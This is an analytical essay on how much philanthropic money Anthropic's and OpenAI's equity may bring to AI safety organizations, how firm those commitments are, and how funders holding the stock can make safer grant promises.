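AI safety organizations can now hope for far more money than FTX offered them, but most of it is in the shares of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, the shares that Anthropic, its founders and its employees had promised to charity were worth nearly $250 billion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was preparing its own listing that autumn.

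Very little of this has got beyond the pledge stage.

| Source | Who owns the shares | How far the commitment has got |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | The founders | Revocable pledges with no named recipients |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | A company that Anthropic owns | Shares set aside, with no payout timetable |
| Anthropic's employees | The employees, until a charity accepts the shares | Pledges, and probably some completed gifts |
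| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | An undisclosed nonprofit | A completed transfer |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | A public spending commitment and some early grants |

### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledges therefore cover about 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at $83 each.

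Anthropic describes these pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. American courts sometimes enforce a pledge that a charity has relied on, but a charity would struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable when the pledge doesn't name it and the donors have said they can withdraw.

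Anthropic's founders have one less reason than most to delay giving. Giving away shares usually means giving away votes, but these founders vote through a jointly owned company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Sataua notes that a founder stays in that company by keeping 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing. A founder could give away the other 98% and still help decide how the company votes its special share.

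Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the very rich tend to give modestly at first, or not at all, though he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Even so, a group that needs to hire in 2027 would get little help from a pledge that the donor fulfils in 2040.

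AI safety may also get only a small part of the money. In a January essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the pledge mostly as a response to the concentration of wealth that AI could cause. At least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children. The founders could keep their promise in full without giving anything to the organizations hoping for the money.

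The founders can't move most of their shares yet because of a lock-up, a period after a listing when existing holders may not sell their shares and often may not give them away. According to Canelakes, this lock-up lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. It could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and some shares may become available around day 180, in mid-May 2027.

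### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

When Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October, the 5% stake still needed stockholders' approval. But the listing documents it filed eight days later record a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

Anthropic still owns the fund, so no outside charity has a right to the shares. Because the fund is a subsidiary holding its parent's stock, Anthropic has in effect reserved the option to give new stock to good causes, and this remains true until the fund sells the shares or gives them away. That option would be worth least if Anthropic got into trouble, which is also when the company would be most tempted to keep the shares.

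It isn't clear how the fund will turn its shares into grants. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, suggested in ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) that the fund could sell shares or eventually use dividends. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but found it hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract". Anthropic has mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to specific groups of people, with workers whose jobs AI disrupts as its main example. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some of AI policy groups' work.

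Anthropic's board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50. On 4 December the shares touched $124.17. At $124.50 the existing stake would be worth $105 billion, and another 2%, or roughly 340 million shares, would add $42 billion. This makes the fund even more sensitive to the share price, because it can receive extra shares after a rise but not after a fall.

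Anthropic's cash commitments are much smaller and probably firmer, because a lower share price doesn't automatically shrink a promise made in dollars. The company has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027. These total $400 million, less than 1% of the value of the fund's shares. The Bay Area money goes through a donor-advised fund, and the first $500,000 has reached four local causes, including a food bank and a winter shelter.

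### Anthropic's employees

About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees, according to the plan documents as Canelakes describes them. The 3-to-1 match reportedly covers up to half of the equity grant of people who joined by 2024, and the 1-to-1 match covers up to a quarter for those who joined later.

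The terms greatly affect how much charity receives. Suppose two employees each have a grant of 20,000 shares and pledge as much as Anthropic will match. The one who joined in 2023 pledges 10,000 shares and Anthropic adds 30,000, so charity gets 40,000 shares, worth $3.3 million at the listing price. The one who joined in 2025 pledges 5,000 and Anthropic adds 5,000, so charity gets 10,000 shares, worth $830,000.

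TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the matches would add about $53 billion, at $95 a share. On these figures, Anthropic would provide about 70% of the programme's money. The average match would be about 2.3 to 1, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate.

The matching shares are Class N common stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this class the same rights as the ordinary Class A shares except for voting and conversion. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity shouldn't have to accept a lower price for them.

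A pledge of shares becomes irrevocable when a charity (for a donor-advised fund, the sponsoring organization) accepts the shares and becomes their owner. Until then, whether the employee can withdraw depends on the terms of the plan, and a future grantee has no claim on the shares either way. TechCrunch doesn't break down its $23 billion figure into shares that charities already own and shares that employees have only pledged. A grantee who hears that an Anthropic employee "has donated" stock should ask whether the fund has received it.

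Some of the matches may already be hard for Anthropic to withdraw. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a non-cash expense connected to its charitable giving. A company normally records such an expense only once it has given something or can no longer easily avoid giving it.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring. Their lock-up lasts up to 180 days, which would run to about 17 May 2027 if it also starts from the prospectus, though it could end sooner after Anthropic's first-quarter results. After that, the money may still stay in donor-advised funds for years. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the donor-advised fund providers Anthropic works with, expects these donors to give faster than earlier generations did. He has a business reason to be optimistic, but many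 of the donors think the next few years matter most.

A few employees may already have cash to give. In February 2026, shortly after a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. Those who kept their shares have done very well so far, because Anthropic listed nine months later at about four times that valuation. They will be harder to persuade to sell early next time.

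### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit from it.

This transfer probably passes the two ownership tests out of the four for a giving vehicle, since the nonprofit owns the shares and the couple can't take them back. Clawback is also unlikely, because the couple were in no apparent financial trouble when they gave the shares.

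It is harder to tell who decides on grants and what the nonprofit now holds. Its name and board don't seem to be public, and neither does any record of it selling shares. It could have sold some privately before the listing, but since then it has probably faced the same 180-day lock-up as most other holders, so all its wealth may still be in Anthropic stock.

That matters for grantees of Coefficient Giving, which the couple fund. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 and has been raising its commitments, including one to GiveWell that it increased to $1 billion in July 2026. The couple had other money in foundations long before this transfer, so Coefficient is less exposed to Anthropic than the founders. But a grantee can't easily tell how much of a new commitment depends on Anthropic's share price.

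### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26% in the new for-profit company. The stake was then worth about $130 billion. The foundation said it would spend $25 billion on health research and on making society more resilient to AI, but it set no deadline. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, gave some 200 American nonprofits a total of about $40 million, less than 0.2% of that commitment.

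The foundation owns its shares outright, which puts it in a stronger position than Anthropic's fund. It isn't very independent of the company, since nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. It is also supposed to oversee the company, which gives it a reason to keep its shares that most foundations don't have.

But the $25 billion was only about a fifth of the stake's value. The shares could lose 80% of their October 2025 value and still cover it. After a 90% fall they would be worth $13 billion, enough for about half. By June 2026 investors had valued OpenAI at $730 billion, up from $500 billion at the restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This should have widened the margin, even though selling new shares to investors will have reduced the foundation's percentage. How much a crash would hurt the foundation's grantees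 depends on how many shares the foundation has sold by then and how much of the $25 billion it has promised to particular organizations.

### How much the share price matters

TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and its matches were worth about $156 billion in total when the shares were trading at around $95. That is roughly 1.64 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion. The estimate excludes the founders' 1.35 billion pledged shares.

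| Share price | When | Fund, employees and matches | Founders' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | Listing price, 18 November | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $95.00 | Early trading, 19 November | $156 billion | $128 billion |
| $87.64 | Close, 23 November | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| $73.85 | Low, later that week | $121 billion | $100 billion |
| $106.45 | Close, 30 November | $175 billion | $144 billion |
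| $114.44 | Morning of 4 December | $188 billion | $155 billion |
| $11.44 | After a 90% fall from there | $19 billion | $15 billion |

AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports the late November prices, and *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports the December price. In less than two weeks, between the November low and the peak on 4 December, the value of the fund, the pledges and the matches rose by about $83 billion, around ten times what Coefficient Giving has directed in its history. A charity that based its plans on any of these figures would have had to rewrite them within days.

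The totals also combine promises of very different strength. In October, Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would be dedicated to the "public good", according to ABC News. The fund is 5%, and TechCrunch estimates that the employees' pledges and matches add a little under 5%. The total apparently gets near 20% only if it includes the founders' pledges of about 8%, which the founders can withdraw.

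All of these promises depend on the same stock, so a grantee should treat them as a single donor's promise when it sets its reserve. Stock in other technology companies wouldn't necessarily fall at the same time. On 23 November, for example, the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. OpenAI's value would probably fall along with Anthropic's if investors lost faith in AI companies generally, but perhaps not if Anthropic only lost customers to OpenAI.

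The share price could fall when the lock-ups end in 2027, because many holders will be free to sell at once. Politics could also lower the price. AiSeek links the recent trading to a debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. Some AI safety organizations support a slowdown, and if they succeeded, they might reduce their own donors' wealth.

### Is this money safer than FTX's?

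Anthropic's donors differ from Sam Bankman-Fried in one important way, which is that nobody has suggested they are giving away other people's money, as he did. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told the publication Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of equity that employees had earned legitimately. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also argues that Anthropic's value rests on a real product with real revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

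Kaufman is right about most gifts, though gifts made after a crash by an employee who had borrowed heavily against Anthropic shares could be an exception. The company's matching donations look safer. When Anthropic issues new shares to a charity, the other shareholders' stakes shrink, but the company doesn't give away cash or equipment that its creditors could have seized.

Honestly owned shares can still lose their value, however, and Transformer itself warns that the AI bubble could burst. The listing price valued Anthropic at about 46 times its 2026 revenue, if revenue in the second half of the year merely matches the first. That price makes sense only if investors expect revenue to keep growing very fast. If it grows more slowly than they hoped, Anthropic could remain a large, honest business and still lose most of its market value.

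Even after a 90% fall, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matches would be worth about $19 billion, over 100 times what the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022. The harm to grantees would therefore depend on how much donors had already promised them. Donors have so far promised particular organizations very little, so a crash this winter would mostly disappoint people hoping for grants. A crash in 2028 could be much worse if donors had by then signed multi-year grants that they planned to pay by selling shares later.

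## How could a funder with AI company stock make safer commitments?

A funder whose wealth is in Anthropic or OpenAI shares can avoid most of this danger by selling shares before it signs grants. If the shares then crashed, the funder could promise less the next year but could still pay the grants it had already signed.

### Sell first, then sign

The safest procedure has four steps:

1. While clearly solvent, the donor irrevocably gives shares to an independent entity, such as a foundation whose board the donor doesn't control.
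2. The entity sells enough shares to cover the grants it is about to promise.
3. It puts the proceeds in Treasury bills that mature as the payments fall due, and never uses them as security for a loan.
4. The entity itself signs the grant agreements.

The gift comes before the sale because that order usually saves tax. If the entity signs grant commitments before it sells the stock, its grantees bear the risk that the price falls in the meantime, and the entity may keep delaying the sale in the hope of a better price.

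The entity's firm promises, the ones it means to pay whatever happens to the stock, should never exceed its safe assets:

**Room for new firm promises = safe assets − firm promises not yet paid**

The funder should also leave enough for its own running costs. Anything it offers beyond this limit is contingent, and the funder should say so in the grant letter.

Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in one AI company's shares and $200 million in Treasury bills, and has no unpaid promises. It wants to promise $100 million a year for three years, but the rule allows only two firm years. The foundation can make the third year contingent, or sell $100 million of shares and make all three years firm.

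The table shows what the foundation would own if the share price fell just after the foundation promised the full $300 million. The figures don't account for tax or interest.

| Fall in share price | Assets if it sold nothing first | Assets if it sold $100 million first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $400 million | $480 million |
| 90% | $300 million | $390 million |
| 95% | $250 million | $345 million |
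| 100% | $200 million | $300 million |

Without the extra sale, the foundation can pay all its grants after an 80% fall in the company's shares, and can barely do so after a 90% fall. After a 95% fall, it is $50 million short. If it paid the first two years in full, the third year's grantees would get half of what it promised them. With the extra sale, it can pay everyone even if the shares become worthless.

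Even the 80% fall would do a lot of damage. Berger and Favaloro modeled Open Philanthropy's global health giving in 2022 and found that it should spend roughly 8–10% of its remaining assets each year. At that rate, a foundation with $1.2 billion would spend $96 million to $120 million a year, so a plan to give $100 million looks reasonable. After the fall, the same rate would give $32 million to $40 million. The foundation would still owe $300 million of its remaining $400 million, so grantees hoping for renewals would probably get very little.

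Some funders will think this rule is too strict, since a company with billions of dollars in revenue is unlikely to lose over 90% of its value. They could instead count shares at a tenth of their market price, which would let the foundation promise all three years without selling any. But the strict rule only requires the foundation to sell a tenth of its shares, so it gives up little by following it. The choice is harder for a foundation with no Treasury bills, which would have to sell 30% of its shares under the strict rule.

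### How to word a contingent promise

In the autumn of 2021, Open Philanthropy announced "tentative plans" to give GiveWell's recommended charities $500 million in each of 2022 and 2023. A footnote to the announcement, now on Coefficient Giving's website, said the figure could change if there was material news about Open Philanthropy's assets, its standard for grants or its other opportunities. That December, Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021) reported that the $500 million a year was expected to "continue indefinitely", largely because of the soaring value of Dustin Moskovitz's stock in Facebook and Asana. Open Philanthropy later cut the planned amount for 2022 to $350 million.

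After the cut, GiveWell (2022) lowered its fundraising forecast for that year to $500 million to $600 million, although it thought it could find up to $750 million of good grants.

In 2023, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen announced that Open Philanthropy was committing $300 million at once to support GiveWell over the next three years. This came to $100 million a year, a fifth of the annual amount it had tentatively planned. They wanted GiveWell to have predictable support and time to adjust. GiveWell had already been spending carefully because Open Philanthropy had warned it of a possible cut.

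Open Philanthropy had called its plan tentative, so it didn't break a promise, but other people still counted on the money. The later commitment was much smaller and much easier to plan around.

A contingent promise should therefore state, next to the dollar amount, a test that the grantee can check. For the $3 million grant in the earlier example, a funder with cash for only two years could write: "We will pay a third $1 million if we have sold at least $100 million of shares by 1 June 2028. We will tell you by 15 June whether we have." The grantee could offer two-year contracts now and extend them in June 2028.

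### While the shares are locked up

Most holders of Anthropic stock can't sell until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 two days later. A donor who had based a grant budget on the opening price would have lost about a fifth of it before they could sell any shares.

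Some lock-ups let a holder give shares to a charity that accepts the same restrictions. A donor with such an agreement can give the shares before the lock-up ends. This protects the shares from the donor's future creditors, but not from a fall in price.

A funder can also use these months to choose grantees, check their budgets and sign contingent awards that take effect once it has sold enough shares, so that grantees get their money sooner after the lock-up ends. Grantees shouldn't hire because of such an award, though. ABC News reported that nonprofits were already preparing to scale up when Anthropic listed. The safest preparations are ones that cost little to abandon, such as drafting a hiring plan rather than signing a five-year lease.

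If a group needs money now, a funder with other assets can make a bridge grant to cover its costs until the AI donor is free to sell. For a group that spends $83,000 a month, a bridge from December 2026 to the end of July 2027 would cost about $667,000. That would give the donor roughly ten weeks after the main lock-up to sell shares and pay. The money should be a grant, because a loan would leave the group with a debt it couldn't repay if the donor's shares collapsed. The bridge funder has to accept that nobody may take over the funding when the bridge ends.

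Donors may also be tempted to borrow against their stock. Many lock-up agreements forbid this, so a donor should check the terms first. Even where it is allowed, such a loan can put the grant back at risk.

Suppose a donor with $10 million of locked shares borrows $3 million against them to fund the three-year grant. The lender can demand repayment if the shares are worth less than $6 million, twice the loan, which would take a 40% fall. The donor can't sell the locked shares to repay it.

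How much the grantee keeps depends on how much of the borrowed cash it has received by then. If the donor paid it all $3 million at the start, the grantee can normally keep the money, because the donor had $10 million of shares at that point to cover a $3 million debt. If the donor paid only $1 million and kept the rest for later installments, the lender could demand the remaining $2 million. A donor who borrows should therefore pay the whole grant immediately. A foundation shouldn't borrow against its shares for this purpose, because a bad loan would endanger all its grantees.

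### Dollars, shares or a formula

A funder can promise a fixed number of dollars, a fixed number of shares, or an amount set by a formula. Suppose the share price is $100 and the funder wants to give about $1 million a year. The table shows what a grantee would receive for the year if the price had doubled or fallen by 90%.

| Yearly promise | Price at $200 | Price at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, if the funder still has it |
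| 10,000 shares | $2 million | $100,000 |
| 10,000 times the year's lowest share price | At most $2 million | At most $100,000 |
| $500,000 from Treasury bills, plus 5,000 shares | $1.5 million | $550,000 |

A funder that sets aside shares can always keep a promise made in shares, but the grantee has to pay its staff in dollars. A promise in dollars suits the grantee much better, provided the funder has the cash. A promise that combines the two gives the grantee a minimum it can rely on when hiring, plus a share of any gains.

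The best-documented formula pledge in AI safety came from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose fund later helped Lightcone pay its FTX settlement. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he publicly committed to make grants each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the Ethereum network's cryptocurrency. He published the results every spring, starting with *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021), which reported $4.3 million in grants, about twice the minimum. The figures below come from his posts for 2021 through 2024.

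| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum due | Grants made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

Over the five years, Tallinn gave about $144 million, roughly 40% more than he had promised. The minimum rose in 2022 even though cryptocurrency prices crashed, because the formula used each year's lowest price and the 2022 low was still above the 2021 low. For the same reason, the 2021 boom had barely increased what he owed.

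The formula was also very safe for the donor. Anyone who sells 20,000 ether during a year gets at least that year's lowest price, so a donor who set aside 100,000 ether in 2020 could have kept this promise however far the price fell. The recipients bore all the risk, because if ether had dropped to $100 in 2024, the minimum would have been $2 million instead of $42 million.

A grantee couldn't have based its budget on the pledge. The year's lowest price isn't final until 31 December, and the pledge covered Tallinn's total giving, not any one organization's share. Tallinn made most of his 2020 grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, so a group still had to win a grant there.

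Donors with Anthropic stock could copy the formula to set their total giving and still make each grant in dollars, backed by cash. The field would then know roughly how much to expect, and could notice if a donor quietly stopped giving.

### Pledges from donor-advised funds

Many Anthropic employees will give through donor-advised funds. US law taxes a donor who gets more than an incidental benefit from a grant out of such a fund, and having the fund pay off a binding pledge could look like one. IRS's *Notice 2017-73* (2017) takes a fairly relaxed view. It reasons that the sponsoring organization can't easily tell a binding pledge from a statement of good intentions, so the fund may make a grant to a charity the donor has pledged to support if three conditions hold:

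- The sponsoring organization doesn't mention a pledge when it makes the grant.
- The donor and the donor's family get no other benefit from the grant that is more than incidental.
- The donor doesn't try to claim a tax deduction for the grant.

The charity may then treat the pledge as paid. Donors can rely on these conditions until the IRS issues further guidance. Private foundations do not get this relief, because they usually have much closer ties to their donors.

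Some lawyers are more cautious. Mondaq's *How donors, advisors and grantees of donor advised funds may be impacted* recommends that these funds not pay legally enforceable pledges, because the notice covers only one of the taxes on them. An older IRS ruling treats a payment of someone's binding pledge as a gift to that person, who then gives it to the charity. If the IRS applied that reasoning here, it could charge a different tax, on payments from donor-advised funds to individuals.

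A donor can avoid the problem by signing a nonbinding statement of intent, then recommending the whole grant as soon as the account has the money. The statement gives the grantee no legal claim, so the grantee should wait for the payment before hiring anyone.

Several employees can fund a grant that none of them could afford alone. Suppose 12 of them each have $250,000 in a donor-advised fund and want to support the $3 million project together. If a different group of four paid the $1 million due each year, the third year's funding would depend on four people still wanting to recommend the same grant two years later.

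It would be safer for all 12 employees to each recommend their full $250,000 now to a public charity that agrees to hold the money for the project. That charity would buy Treasury bills and sign a grant agreement to pay $1 million a year. If money from only eight employees had arrived by the signing date, the charity would have $2 million and should promise only two years of payments.

US tax law allows this. Payments from a donor-advised fund to an ordinary public charity are generally not taxable, and a fund that pays only one named organization doesn't count as a donor-advised fund. Naming a second organization as a fallback might void that exception, so a lawyer should draft the clause on what happens if the grantee closes.

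Employees who don't want to organize this themselves can join a pooled fund. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving now has separate funds for areas such as AI safety, open to donors who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services. A pooled fund protects its grantees only if it also sells the donated shares before it promises grants, because most of its new donors may own the same stock.

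### Terms a grantee should ask for

A grantee that is negotiating with any of these donors should try to get four things in writing:

- Payment dates. Each installment should have a calendar date. If a payment depends on a report or on a sale of shares, the agreement should state the test and the deadline.
- Source of funds. The agreement should name the entity that will pay, and state its safe assets and its unpaid firm promises on the day it signs.
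- Notice of changes. The funder should tell the grantee within, say, ten working days if its safe assets fall below its unpaid promises or if it expects to miss a payment.
- A wind-down payment. The grantee should receive about three months of costs at the start, and be allowed to use them to close the project in an orderly way if the funder stops paying.

The source of a grant matters for the grantee's independence as well as its financial security. METR, which evaluates AI models, told the publication Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. A group with a policy like that needs to know whose money it would get from a pooled fund.

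The wind-down payment is worth the most because it is the only one of the four that puts cash in the grantee's account. A funder that promised to pay it later might be bankrupt when it was due. In the $3 million example, the donor could pay $1.25 million on the first day and reduce the last installment to $750,000, keeping the total the same. At month 10 the grantee would have about $417,000 left instead of $167,000, enough for five months instead of two.

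Small groups may not dare to ask a rich donor for its balance sheet, so funders could put the same terms in their standard agreements.

### What the caution costs

A funder that sells early misses some of the gain if the stock goes up. If the shares in the worked example doubled, the foundation that had sold an extra $100 million would own $2.1 billion instead of $2.2 billion, about 5% less. Many Anthropic employees think the company is worth more than its market price, according to Transformer, so they will expect to lose more than that by selling.

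But most of AI safety's likely new donors own the same stock. If it doubles, the field will have plenty of money and the foundation's missing $100 million will hardly matter, but if it crashes, the foundation's Treasury bills may be some of the only money left. This is a strong reason for donors in this field to sell earlier than they would for their own benefit. The argument is weaker for causes with many other funders. GiveWell, for example, expected $421 million for 2024 from donors other than Open Philanthropy.

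Firm promises also make it harder for a funder to change its mind. About 75% of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its own global health programs in 2024 came from budgets it had already promised to its staff, according to Berger and Oehlsen. When it raised its standard for grants, the higher standard mostly affected whether it started new programs. In AI safety, where a research plan from 2026 may look pointless by 2028, a funder could reasonably prefer to commit firmly to two years of funding and make the third year conditional.

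The rule also means fewer grants at first, which is a serious objection if money is most valuable now. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio has argued that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities you care about, your own dollars do more good before it arrives. Suppose a research group has $1.5 million this year and expects $6 million in 2028. A gift of $300,000 would add 20% to its budget now, but only 5% then.

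This is a good argument for selling shares and making grants sooner, but not for promising money the funder doesn't have. The argument conflicts with the rule only over how to use the cash. A foundation with $200 million in Treasury bills could promise $100 million a year for two years, or spend all $200 million on one-year grants now. If it is confident that 2027 matters most, it can choose the one-year grants, as long as it tells grantees it has set nothing aside for 2028.

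A field can also use only so much money well at short notice. In 2025, a reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for spending the rest of his money, given how soon very advanced AI might arrive. He replied that he had none, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on".
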